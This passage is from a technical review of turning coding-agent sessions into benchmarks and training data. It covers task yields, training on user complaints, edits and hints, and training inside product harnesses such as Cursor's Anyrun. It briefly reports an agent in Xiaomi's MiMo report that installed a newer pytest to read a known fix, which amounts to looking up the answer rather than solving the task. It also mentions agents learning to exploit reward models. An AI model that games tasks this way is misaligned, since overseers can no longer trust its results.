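Private material can remain in any part of a task, including file paths and test data. Lv and colleagues screened every candidate for names, passwords, internal addresses and proprietary files, and replaced what they could without changing the task. People then reviewed each package and rejected any they couldn't make safe. A final audit of all 281 packages found no remaining private content. Baumann and colleagues use automatic tools to strip personal details and passwords from SWE-chat before each release.

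A company training only its own agent may not need to publish anything, and Lu and colleagues are keeping their company tasks internal. Cleaning also changes what the agent practises on, because a made-up customer table is usually smaller and neater than the real one.

### How few sessions become tasks

SWE-Together turned 109 of 11,260 sessions into tasks (0.97%). The rate was low for all four sources. SWE-chat supplied 48 tasks from 5,851 sessions (0.8%), and DataClaw, a collection of donated sessions, supplied 29 from 2,228 (1.3%). Another 23 came from 2,397 sessions with the coding agent Pi (1.0%), and 9 from 784 sessions on the payments system Hyperswitch (1.1%). At the overall rate, 10,000 tasks would take about 1.03 million sessions.

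Wu and colleagues don't say how many sessions they lost at each stage, but Lv and colleagues do.

| Stage of RealClawBench | Remaining | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded sessions | 110,170 | – |
| Sessions with tools available | 76,155 | 31% |
| After removing automated messages | 40,713 | 47% |
| Clear request, no secrets, no duplicates | 6,995 | 83% |
| Result that a program could check | 5,260 | 25% |
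| Drafted as tasks | 414 | 92% |
| Passed final review | 281 | 32% |

The overall yield of 0.26% probably understates what the method could produce. Lv and colleagues built tasks from only a sample of the sessions, which may explain much of the drop from 5,260 to 414. If they had drafted tasks from all 5,260 and the same share had passed review, they would have had about 3,600 tasks, a yield of 3.2%.

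SessionFarmer made 242 tasks from 5,851 SWE-chat sessions, while SWE-Together made 48 from the same sessions. SessionFarmer discarded most of its 2,708 groups of linked checkpoints early, 1,393 because no session had clearly contributed to the code and most of the rest because they contained no suitable piece of work. Later, it discarded 34 tasks because the original developer's solution failed a code-quality check.

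| Task set | Starting material | Tasks | Yield | Sessions for 10,000 tasks | Range of model scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealClawBench | 110,170 sessions | 281 | 0.26% | 3.9 million | 43–66% |
| SWE-Together | 11,260 sessions | 109 | 0.97% | 1.03 million | 40–63% |
| SessionFarmer, public | 5,851 sessions | 242 | 4.1% | 242,000 | 21–39% |
| SessionFarmer, company | 375 sessions | 56 | 14.9% | 67,000 | 16–21% |
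| REAP | Tens of thousands of code changes | 132 | Under 1% | – | 43–58% |

Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest on RealClawBench, Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Together and Kimi K3 on SessionFarmer's public tasks. GPT-5.6 Terra was the only model tested on SessionFarmer's company tasks. On REAP's tasks, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly equal top scores. These scores are weak evidence of which task set is hardest, because the models and scoring rules differ. SessionFarmer, for instance, also requires a solution to meet a standard of code quality.

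The largest developers could collect a million sessions; a single Anthropic study of Claude Code sampled about 400,000. Most companies have far fewer, although one with a single well-maintained codebase might come closer to SessionFarmer's 15%.

Computing costs matter less. Each of SessionFarmer's public tasks took about 106 minutes of machine time and 18 million input tokens (the chunks of text a model reads) to produce, including work on candidates it later rejected. Most of those tokens were cheap repeats from a cache.

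### What survives the filter

The surviving tasks differ from the work users brought. Jha and colleagues filter out visual interface changes, documentation, test writing and multi-turn debugging, because their tests can't check these or their method can't yet handle them. They also remove vague requests, and expect the remaining tasks to be cleaner and better specified than production traffic. SWE-Together excludes deployments and work on live services. These are the activities that the JetBrains study found missing from benchmarks, along with the outside systems that make real work hard to imitate.

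These methods also tend to exclude failed sessions. REAP needs a change that the developer merged, so it can't use a session in which the user gave up. SWE-Together drops sessions in which the user wrote most of the final code, and some of those users may have taken over because the agent was doing badly. Agent developers would especially want to train on such sessions, but the sessions often lack the known solution that a verifier needs.

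To test whether their filters had distorted the mix of tasks, Lv and colleagues compared the final 281 tasks with the 76,155 tool-using sessions on task type and on the numbers of user turns, available tools and tool calls. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (0 for identical distributions) stayed below 0.05 on all four. In a separate comparison of task categories, RealClawBench differed from real use by 0.146 and SWE-bench by 0.615. The tasks therefore follow the broad pattern of use at that company far better than a standard benchmark does.

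However, these measures can't detect the losses described above. The stage that required a clear request removed 83% of the sessions but changed none of the four measures by more than 0.015. A request as short as "fix" would probably fail the filter's length rule, while a fuller request for the same repair would pass, and both count as code fixing. Similarly, a query to a live customer database and a query to a small saved file can fall into the same category, so reweighting by category can't correct either loss.

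Mining sessions therefore reduces the mismatch between training and real use in tasks, but can reintroduce some of it in services and users. The agent practises on real problems, but mostly ones that someone has already solved, whose solutions a program can check, and that don't depend on a live system.

### Whether anyone has trained on these tasks

RealClawBench, SWE-Together, SessionFarmer and REAP have so far produced only benchmarks. In principle, the same package also works for training. AI Engineer (2025) explains in its notes on a conference talk that an evaluation uses the score to measure the model, while reinforcement learning uses it to update the weights. Jha and colleagues make the same point about their tests, but say they have too few tasks for reinforcement learning, which typically needs thousands.

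Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, has come closest to building training data in public. Its talk *Hard-Won Lessons from Building Effective AI Coding Agents* (Pash, 2025) described a provisional "RL Environments Factory", where agents judge whether a real coding session would make a good task, then reconstruct the bug and its fix. *Cline Launches Real-World Benchmark for AI Coding Agents* (2025) reports that the company looks for open-source work on which agents failed and a person had to step in. Cline therefore deliberately keeps the failures that REAP loses. It excludes private code by default, and doesn't appear to have published any gain from training on these tasks.

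No published experiment seems to have trained a model on tasks mined from sessions and measured the improvement. The nearest evidence comes from tasks from other sources. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) trained the open model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 tasks written by experts. The model improved significantly across five independent sets of tasks, and in two harnesses not used in training. If 1,700 good tasks are enough, mining them at SWE-Together's yield would take about 176,000 sessions instead of a million. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes another model trained on coding tasks, which an automated pipeline rebuilt from real repositories.

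Pull requests are also much more likely than sessions to yield a usable task. Qi and colleagues made 900 verified tasks from 1,130 pull requests, or 80%. But pull requests lack the user's own wording and the requirements that emerge during a session, so mining sessions is worth the extra effort only if training on those details makes a better agent. A developer could test this by training two copies of a model on equal numbers of tasks, one on tasks from pull requests and the other on tasks from sessions, and comparing them on recent sessions that neither had seen.

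## Learning from what users say and change

Most recorded sessions can't become practice tasks, but many still contain user reactions to learn from, such as a complaint, a line of code the user fixed by hand, or an order to start over. A developer can train on these reactions directly, without an environment or a verifier. They also come from real users, who are hard to simulate.

Training methods differ in how much of a user's reaction they use. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of training signals by the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, includes an engineer's complaint to a coding agent: "Why isn't the syncToBOrder method being used? I wrote it specifically for this". The agent had ignored an existing method and written a new one. Suppose that it first found and read the right files, then wrote a function named createBOrder, and that after the complaint the code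 was changed to call syncToBOrder instead. A model could learn to predict this whole exchange as text. It could also learn that the user disliked the response, what code the user wanted, or which choice in the response to change.

### Predicting the logged text

The simplest method is the one that language models start with, which is to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it. For a text y₁, …, y_T the loss (the number that training tries to lower) is

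L = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

On the example session, the model would learn to produce createBOrder, then the complaint, then the call to syncToBOrder. Some of this is useful, since the session shows what a real codebase looks like, how engineers object and how an agent recovers. But the loss rewards copying the mistake as much as the repair, even when developers leave the user's messages out of the loss, as they often do.

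Cursor, a popular code editor, supplied trillions of tokens of this data for Grok 4.5, which it trained jointly with SpaceX's AI unit, SpaceXAI, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*. The data record how developers and agents work with code and tools. Cursor doesn't specify the loss, but next-token prediction is the usual choice for so much text. SpaceXAI released the model on 8 July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor a month later, as The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor* reports. The editor is now called Grok Build, according to Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (2026).

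Nobody has published a measure of how much the Cursor data contributed. Measuring it would require training a second model without that data, which is expensive at this size. Comparing later models doesn't isolate its effect either, because other parts of the training also changed. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* describes a longer training run and new worked examples generated by Grok 4.5. Grok 4.7 scored 46.3% on CursorBench 4.0, compared with 40.4% for Grok 4.6, but Cursor's *Grok 4.7 の紹介* also mentions a larger base model and longer reinforcement learning.

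CursorBench is weak evidence about Grok 4.5 because, as Cursor disclosed, an earlier snapshot of Cursor's own codebase accidentally entered the training data. The benchmark's tasks come from Cursor engineers' own sessions, so the model may have already seen the files in a task, or even the finished change. Cursor acknowledged that this gave Grok 4.5 an advantage of unclear size, left CursorBench out of the announced results and removed the snapshot from the data for future models. Any company that both trains on its usage data and builds tests from it runs the same risk, unless it separates the training and test data by project and date.

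Training a model to imitate logged answers can also make it worse. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, fine-tuned the small open model Qwen3-4B on the assistant's replies in real chats. Its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers with those of a reference model, fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 81.9 to 73.2. Many of the logged answers came from older models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a stronger model that imitates them learns to repeat their mistakes. Users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

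### Replies as labels

Developers who want to avoid copying the mistakes can often find them by reading the user's next message. The Qwen Team collected 125,528 trajectories (complete session records) from senior software engineers at its company who used a coding assistant in their daily work. The team removed the model's reasoning, long tool outputs and system prompts, then had a judge model, Qwen-Plus, read each conversation one reply at a time.

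For every reply, the judge records a polarity (positive, neutral or negative), its confidence and, for negative replies, the type of fault. It also records whether the user's verdict was fair, so it can mark a complaint as both negative and unreasonable. It has to cite the user's own words as evidence and choose neutral when in doubt. "Do it" counts as approval of a plan and "Start over" as rejection. Just pasting in an error from the new code also counts as negative. The judge labelled the syncToBOrder complaint "overaction" because the agent had done something outside the user's instructions.

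Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of user replies were neutral, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive. When the agent does well, people usually just make their next request. Execution errors accounted for 57% of the negative replies and misunderstandings for 21%.

The Qwen Team could have trained a reward model on these labels and used it to score new attempts. It decided against this because a stronger agent learns to exploit the difference between such a model and what users want. Instead it trained on the labelled sessions themselves, with a method named Span-KTO. KTO, or Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, learns from separate good and bad examples, so it doesn't need two answers to the same request. A span here is the agent's response to one user request, and each span S has an implicit reward:

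r(S) = Σ over tokens t in S of [log π(yₜ) − log π_ref(yₜ)]

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before training, and each probability depends on the preceding text. The reward is 0 at the start. It rises if training makes the span more likely and falls if training makes it less likely. Next, the method subtracts z, a moving average of the rewards of all spans, to get a(S) = r(S) − z. This discounts any drift that affects all spans alike. The loss for one span is

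- −λ_w · σ(β · a(S)) if the user approved
- −λ_l · σ(−β · a(S)) if the user objected

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, β sets how sharply the loss reacts, and λ_w and λ_l set how much approved and rejected spans count. Neutral text gets the ordinary prediction loss, −log π(yₜ). The total is the average span loss plus the average neutral loss.

Suppose z is 0, λ_l is 1 and β is 0.01, the value that worked best. The rejected createBOrder response starts with a loss of −0.50. If training lowers its reward to −40, the loss falls to −0.60. At a reward of −500, the loss is −0.99, and the push to make the response less likely is under 3% of its initial strength. The model therefore moves away from a rejected response without pushing its probability down indefinitely. A small β suits long responses because r(S) adds up small changes over thousands of tokens.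 Doubling β to 0.02 lowered the average score on three SWE-bench benchmarks from 47.8% to 43.8%, and halving it lowered the score to 45.5%.

Span-KTO scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for plain fine-tuning on the same sessions. On Aone-bench, the company's internal benchmark, it scored 28.1%, compared with 14.8% for plain fine-tuning. A larger gain on Aone-bench is plausible because the training sessions came from the company's engineers, but outsiders can't check how similar those sessions are to the test tasks. All the scores come from each method's best checkpoint, which tends to inflate them.

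Training with Span-KTO appeared to improve the model's behaviour even on tasks it failed. A model judge scored its failed attempts on SWE-bench Verified 34.5% higher for efficiency and 26.5% higher for communication than those of the plainly fine-tuned model. A test suite would not have measured this improvement, but users complain about slow or confusing work as well as wrong code.

An easier way to use the labels is to keep the ordinary prediction loss but give rejected spans less weight. The Qwen Team tried several weights and averaged the results over three SWE-bench benchmarks.

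| Weight on rejected spans | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0 (discarded) | 37.2% |
| 0.5 | 35.1% |
| 0.8 | 44.4% |
| 1 (plain fine-tuning) | 41.8% |

Discarding the rejected spans did worse than keeping them because a rejected response is rarely all bad. In the example, the agent found and read the right files before it wrote the unwanted function, and discarding the response loses those steps too. Rejected responses may also come disproportionately from hard requests, where a model most needs training. Neither reason explains why a weight of 0.5 did even worse than 0, so some of the variation may be noise.

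Span-KTO gives the whole span of a rejected response one label, so it also lowers the probability of the good steps. This probably does little harm, because the same steps are common in neutral responses, where the prediction loss reinforces them. File searches, for example, appear in all kinds of responses, while unwanted duplicate functions are more concentrated in the rejected spans. But the label from any one complaint still doesn't identify which of the model's many choices the user disliked.

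### Edits as targets

When users correct a model's code themselves, they show both that it was wrong and what it should have been. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Tencent built on this idea for its coding assistant, CodeBuddy. The system trains a code-completion model, which suggests a short piece of code at the cursor, a much smaller task than an agent's. More than 10,000 people at Tencent Cloud use it each day, making an average of 273 requests each.

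Each request contains the text before the cursor (the prefix) and the text after it (the suffix), which Echo uses as anchors. The editor keeps sending requests as the developer types, whether or not they accept a suggestion, so Echo can search later requests for the same anchors and extract the text between them. It stops when the developer changes or deletes an anchor or moves to another file. The text between the anchors at that point is the developer's final version.

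This text is often too long to serve as a single suggestion, because people keep typing. A larger "teacher" model therefore cuts it down to the next logical unit, such as one line or one function call. Suppose the completion model had suggested the start of createBOrder, and the developer deleted it, typed a call to syncToBOrder and then added ten lines of logging. Echo would find all eleven lines between the anchors, and the teacher would keep the call. Training then minimises

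L = −Σₜ log π(cₜ | prefix, suffix, c₁, …, cₜ₋₁)

where c is the shortened final version. This is the ordinary prediction loss again, but here the model learns to produce the developer's code instead of its own rejected suggestion.

Sometimes the right answer is to suggest nothing, for instance while someone is deleting code. Echo includes such cases as empty targets, but too many make the model suggest too little. With 50,000 training examples, one empty target for every ten others worked best. Another model filters out code with syntax errors, passwords or malicious patterns.

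Over five months, the share of suggestions that developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Dong and colleagues kept changing the system throughout, so the rise can't be attributed to any one step. They also compared the two models among users outside Tencent, who accepted 25.0% of the original model's suggestions and 37.6% of the new model's. This suggests that the model learned more than the habits of Tencent's own programmers.

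The acceptance rate may overstate the benefit, though. Inside Tencent, it rose by 39% in relative terms, while the AI's share of the code users produced rose from 35.2% to 38.3%, a relative increase of only 9%. A model can raise its acceptance rate by withholding weak suggestions, and Echo trains it to do that. Users benefit from fewer distractions, but the higher rate doesn't mean that the model writes 39% more of the code they need.

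A developer can also treat the same edit as a target to imitate, as a preference for the new version over the old, or as a penalty that grows with the amount of editing. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares these three uses and proves that the best choice depends on the user, the data and the model. A combination of all three did best in the paper's two test domains.

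Edits are harder to use with agents. The final code contains the call to syncToBOrder, but not the search that would have led the agent to it. Users of agents also rarely rewrite code by hand. In SWE-chat, the public collection of coding sessions, Baumann and colleagues found that 59% of the code agents produced survived into users' commits. Users deleted about 30%, the agents themselves overwrote 8%, and users rewrote only about 3%. A deletion leaves no corrected version for a model to imitate, and when users ask the agent for a repair, the useful information is in the request.

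### Corrections as hints

A model can often avoid repeating a mistake after someone points it out. Self-distillation uses this ability to train the model. It shows the model (the "teacher") the correction, records how its probabilities change, and trains the same model (the "student") to produce the new probabilities without seeing the correction.

Kleine Buening and colleagues use the user's next message itself as the hint. They add it to the original request, marked as a future message that should guide the answer. They don't ask for a new answer. Instead, they measure how likely each token of the old answer is with and without the hint:

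Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) − log π(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the conversation so far, o is the user's next message and yᵢ is a token of the answer. Training makes tokens with a positive A more likely and tokens with a negative A less likely. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for only "YES" or "NO" and gets a full sentence that begins with "YES". After the user objects, the extra words get low scores.

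With some invented probabilities, the syncToBOrder complaint would work like this:

| Agent's choice | Probability without hint | Probability with hint | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the file with the order code | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Start a new function | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.5 |
| Call syncToBOrder | 0.05 | 0.80 | +2.8 |

A negative label would have penalized all of the agent's steps, including opening the right file. The hint penalizes the new function but not that step. The agent never made the third choice, so this version of the method makes it more likely only indirectly, by making the new function less likely.

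Kleine Buening and colleagues tested the method on 14,000 real conversations. Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval. These gains are modest, but the answers in the data came from other models, and training Qwen3-4B to imitate the same collection had made it much worse. With randomly chosen conversations, the gains were smaller, and the score on hard maths and coding prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4. The values of A stayed near zero when the user changed the subject, for instance by requesting an email and then asking for 27 × 4.

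*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies hints to OpenClaw, the open-source agent, while people are using it. A server runs the model and receives the user's reply or a tool's result after each step. A judge model rates each step several times as good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0), and the majority rating becomes the reward. If the reply or result contains a usable correction, the judge also writes it as a short hint. "Thanks, looks good" produces a reward but no hint. The complaint about syncToBOrder would produce a reward and a hint such as "use the existing syncToBOrder method".

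The loss combines the two:

L = w_RL · L_GRPO + w_OPD · L_OPD

The first term is the usual reinforcement learning loss, based on the reward. The second is the on-policy distillation loss, which moves the student towards the teacher. Both terms have a weight of 1 by default. Every scored step has a reward, while hints are rarer but carry more information.

A bad hint can make the teacher so different from the student that training becomes unstable. The judge therefore writes several candidate hints, and the system chooses the one that gives the most overlap between the student's and teacher's most likely tokens. The system also limits how much any one token can count. With the limit of 1 that Wang and colleagues used for personal agents, the −2.5 in the table would become −1.

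The distillation loss covers the student's four most likely tokens at each point, so it can directly raise the probability of a call to syncToBOrder that the agent didn't choose, provided the call is among those four. Otherwise, the loss can only make the alternatives less likely. Self-distillation mostly teaches a model to do unprompted what it can already do when told.

To measure how fast the agent adapts, Wang and colleagues simulated three users who worked on school maths problems. A student wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. They counted the agent as adapted once its first response satisfied the user's unstated preference in three sessions in a row. The table gives the average number of sessions this took when the three users shared one model and when each had their own.

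| Method | Shared model | Separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Rewards only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (stored notes) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee (stored notes) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Rewards and hints work better together than apart. But with a separate model for each user, the full method was no faster than Mem0 or Cognee, which save notes about the user and leave the model's weights unchanged. Those notes take up space in every prompt, which training the model avoids.

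The three preferences were also simple enough for a program to detect. The teaching assistant, for example, objected to any grading shorter than 100 tokens. Ten sessions may be enough to learn such a habit, but an engineer's views on how to structure a codebase are much less regular. Real users may also give less useful corrections than simulated ones. *TellOnce* (2026) compared a different simulated user with five researchers. The simulated user recognised 95% of the occasions for a correction, but its feedback expressed the researcher's actual preference only 67% of the time.

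Cursor used hints to train Composer 2.5, a successor to the coding model described in its technical report. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of an agent that calls a nonexistent tool, gets the error "Tool not found" and carries on. One such mistake among hundreds of calls barely changes the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a reminder of the available tools just before the faulty call, which makes the wrong tool less likely and a valid one more likely. It then trains the model to match these probabilities without the reminder, for that turn only. The rest of the rollout still gets the ordinary reward.

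Cursor writes these hints for training rollouts, and they don't have to come from users. It has applied them to tool errors, coding style and communication, but hasn't published how much they contributed to Composer 2.5. Cursor also updates deployed models from live use, separately from this method.

*The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) provides some independent evidence for hints aimed at a single step. Criticism tied to the steps of a solution beat GRPO by 16.1 points and beat hints containing a reference solution by 5.3. A reference solution differs from the model's attempt in wording and approach almost everywhere, so it pushes the model to change even correct steps. For the same reason, the user's remark about syncToBOrder may be a better hint than the finished code.

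One user's correction may also be wrong for other users. If one engineer dislikes comments in code, a shared model could stop writing them for everyone. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) addresses this by giving the teacher and student the same running description of the user, but showing the next message only to the teacher. The student can then link the preference to that description instead of learning it as a general rule.

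### Silence, unfair complaints and accepted mistakes

All of these methods depend on users reacting, which they often don't do. The last response in a session never gets a reply. The Qwen data has about 4.3 rounds per session, so nearly a quarter of its responses go unanswered. Some users left because the job was done and others because they gave up. Kleine Buening and colleagues had to drop about 6,000 of their 20,000 conversations because those conversations contained only one request and one answer.

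A neutral reply is ambiguous too, because the user may be satisfied or may have given up. Span-KTO trains the model to imitate responses that received neutral replies, which assumes that most of them were acceptable. But the share of neutral replies depends on the judge's instructions. The pushback rate in SWE-chat, about 46%, is more than twice the Qwen Team's share of negative replies. The users differ, but the Qwen judge was also told to choose neutral when in doubt, so its neutral group probably includes some mild complaints. A record of whether the user kept the code would help to distinguish satisfied users from those who gave up.

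Unfair complaints appear to be a smaller problem, at least among professionals. The Qwen judge rated 98.9% of all verdicts as reasonable and flagged about 0.8% of the negative ones as blaming the assistant unfairly. A developer can drop the flagged verdicts or give them less weight. But the judge is given only the conversation, so if a user blames the agent's code for an outside service's failure, the complaint may look fair. Less experienced users may misplace blame more often than senior engineers. Users also change their minds, and training shouldn't penalize a model for following the original request.

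Hints don't solve this, because the teacher tends to follow whatever the user wrote. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't by itself distinguish a helpful correction from a harmful one, even when no one is trying to abuse it.

Mistakes that users accept are the hardest to catch. Baumann and colleagues ran a security scanner on the code in SWE-chat. Commits written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for commits written entirely by people. Yet users kept 65% of the agent's code when it wrote almost everything, compared with 56% when they shared the writing. The projects and tasks may differ, but the pattern is consistent with people checking less when they delegate more. If so, training that treats kept code as good code would reinforce flaws that nobody noticed.

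Edits have the same weakness, since a developer's final version may be a quick hack to meet a deadline. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this and call for an automatic check that the final code is well engineered. Until such a check exists, teams training agents could at least run tests and a security scanner on accepted code before training on it.

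## Training inside the same software that users run

A model trained on real tasks and real corrections can still do badly if the product gives it unfamiliar tools. Some developers avoid this by training the model inside the product's harness.

### How a model comes to depend on its harness

The harness sets the names and arguments of the tools, the wording of error messages, and the order of instructions, files and earlier messages in the prompt. When a session exceeds the context window (the amount of text a model can read at once), the harness selects what to cut or summarise.

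Harnesses can differ in how a model edits a file. One may require the exact text to replace and its replacement, while another requires a patch, a block of lines marked as added or removed. Both formats can make the same change, but a model with thousands of practice edits in one may make mistakes in the other. *Codex Models in Third-Party Harnesses* (2026), a post on a personal blog, describes a harness in which performance dropped noticeably when people switched to OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The fix was to give those models `apply_patch`, the patch tool they were trained to use, and keep the standard editing tools for other companies' models.

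Reinforcement learning creates this dependence because it strengthens whatever makes a rollout succeed, whether that is good reasoning or a habit that merely suits the interface. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* lists three symptoms: a model may produce malformed tool calls when the format changes, do worse when the conversation history appears in a different order, or stop planning when the harness no longer prompts it to.

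The harness also affects how agents fail. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks and found that each harness had typical failures, whichever model it ran. Agents in OpenCode, for instance, tended to idle in loops until time ran out.

### One rollout in Cursor's training system

Cursor ran the training environments for Composer 2 on Anyrun, the same platform that runs its Cloud Agents for customers. Anyrun is Cursor's platform for running untrusted code, and Cloud Agents work on the company's servers instead of the user's own computer. When the training program needs an environment, it sends a request to an Anyrun cluster, which starts a virtual machine (an isolated simulated computer) with a complete development setup that can include a browser and a desktop.

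The model then receives a prompt with the same parts as the product's: a system message, the format for tool calls, information about recent files, past user messages and the current task. It can read and edit files, run shell commands, and search the code or the web. The virtual machine starts with a shared library of these tools. Some tools, such as semantic search (which finds code by meaning instead of exact wording), need services outside the machine. For these, Cursor runs a shadow deployment, a second copy of its production backend that serves training and data preparation. This gives the model the product's real tools and keeps the training load off the servers that customers use.

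The agent's internet requests pass through a service named Anygress, which enforces rules about what the agent may contact and strips sensitive headers. Anygress redirects traffic at the network level and installs a trusted certificate when the machine starts, so programs connect as they normally would. Many other proxies rely instead on settings that programs can read.

Cursor controls this access to prevent harm outside the environment. Open access can also let agents look up answers. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on its own models, describes an agent that had to fix an old bug in the testing tool pytest. The agent installed a newer release of pytest and read the fix there.

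Anyrun can save a snapshot of a machine's files and memory, or fork the machine into two copies that continue from the same point. After a crash, Cursor can use a snapshot to rebuild the environment and pass it to the verifier, which avoids the expense of repeating a long rollout. Staff can also save the final state of a rollout and inspect it later.

Training keeps updating the model's weights while rollouts run. The servers that run the model can load an update partway through a rollout, so the later actions come from a newer version and are less off-policy. Cursor sends these servers only the differences between versions, which take up a few gigabytes for a model of about a trillion parameters.

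Cursor evaluates a checkpoint using versions of the production backend and editor that stay fixed during the test, so a product update partway through can't change the score. Staff can use the same setup to try a new prompt or tool before customers see it.

Each Anyrun cluster manages hundreds of thousands of virtual machines and can start more than 500 a second, which matters because training requests arrive in bursts. The Composer 2 run used graphics processors in three regions and ordinary processors in four. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says Cursor also borrowed processors from its previous model when few customers were using it.

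Running this much real software also produces errors unrelated to the model. The team behind KAT-Coder, a coding model from the Chinese company Kuaishou, found at least one sandbox failure in roughly 16% of its early rollouts. Wrong system settings alone corrupted the verifier's output on 6 to 7% of samples, which rewarded some failures and penalised some successes. The team first blamed the learning algorithm and spent considerable effort tuning it. Repairing the sandbox brought the overall error rate below 2%.

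### Deliberate differences and product-specific rewards

Cursor deliberately makes some tools check their arguments more strictly in training than in production, so that the model learns to make precise calls. If a tool accepted a slightly wrong argument without an error, the model would not be penalised for the imprecise call. Cursor also removes certain tools from some environments to make the model easier to steer, presumably because a model that always has every tool can come to rely too heavily on one.

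An agent trained in the same software that users run can still develop bad habits. During training, Composer 2 began to write long passages of reasoning into code comments, and at times it ignored every tool except the terminal. Cursor watches for such habits and adds rewards to counter them, alongside its standing rewards for coding style, communication and proper use of tools.

A further term discourages unnecessary work:

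C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x combines the tokens the model writes and reads, its tool calls and its turns, while k and q set the shape of the curve. With the invented values k = 1 and q = 2, the penalty is x/(1 + x). Going from one unit of effort to two adds 0.17, while going from nine to ten adds only 0.009. An extra step therefore adds much more to the penalty on a quick request, where the user is waiting, than on a long job. Cursor found that the model learned from the penalty to save time, for example by making several tool calls in parallel.

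The final reward also trains Composer 2 to summarize its own work, which most products leave to the harness. When its context fills up, the model writes a summary and continues from that. Every token the model produces along the way, including the summaries, gets the final reward, so summaries that keep the important details become more likely. Cursor reports that this produces fewer errors and uses far fewer tokens than compressing the conversation with a separate prompt. According to Cassano, the model has a context window of 200,000 tokens but works through millions in training.

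Xiaomi considers production harnesses a poor fit for reinforcement learning because the model can learn to ignore the many instructions in them that the reward doesn't measure. Cursor's extra rewards partly address this, but someone has to notice each neglected instruction and find a way to score it.

### What other companies do

Cognition makes the coding agent Devin and owns the editor Windsurf. It trained its model SWE-1.5 with Cascade, the harness inside Windsurf, according to TestingCatalog's *Cognition launches SWE-1.5 with 950 tokens per second*. The rollouts ran on Devin's underlying system, which can handle tens of thousands of machines at once, according to a passage from Cognition quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog.

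The preview of the next version, SWE-1.6, scored 51.7% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 40.1% for SWE-1.5, according to Aigazine. Both models ran in Cascade with Windsurf's own prompt and settings, according to Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, so the gain can't come from a better match between the model and the software. Cognition had also added many more training environments and improved its data. Its staff still found that the preview overthought problems and checked its own work too much, the sort of habits that Cursor's extra rewards target. Cognition has since released SWE-1.7, which came from the last and largest of the four training runs described in ZenML's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for AI Coding Agents*.

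OpenAI has published less about its method. OpenAI (2025) says it trained codex-1, the first model behind its coding agent Codex, with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks in a variety of environments. Willison (2026) quotes Gabriel Chua, an OpenAI engineer, as saying that the company trains its Codex models in the presence of the harness. Willison adds that he had not seen an insider acknowledge this before. But OpenAI also offers GPT-5-Codex to outside developers, who may run it in their own harness (*Introducing upgrades to Codex*, 2025).

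*Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a compromise in which supervised training uses worked examples from three outside harnesses, but reinforcement learning then runs only in the harness that customers use. The examples keep the outside harnesses' planning aids, reminders and context compression methods. During reinforcement learning, several thousand containers are active at a time.

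### Evidence that matching the harness helps

The clearest test comes from Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*. They trained two copies of a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B. One was trained in a plain harness with little more than a shell. The other was trained in a harness to which a stronger model kept adding tools and automatic messages, such as a tool that runs the relevant tests before the agent submits its work. They then tested both copies in both harnesses and measured the percentage of tasks solved.

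| Harness in training | Harness in testing | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 52.2 | 28.0 | 34.6 |
| Plain | Extended | 54.2 | 33.3 | 36.9 |
| Extended | Plain | 52.8 | 29.6 | 35.0 |
| Extended | Extended | 57.6 | 37.3 | 39.7 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the extra tools raised the score of the model that had never used them by 2.0 points and the score of the model that had trained with them by 4.8 points. Training with the tools therefore increased the gain by 2.8 points, and it increased the gain by 2.4 points on each of the other two benchmarks. The difference was statistically significant across the three benchmarks combined. But each copy of the model was trained only once, so a second run might give somewhat different figures, and a larger model might need less training with the tools.

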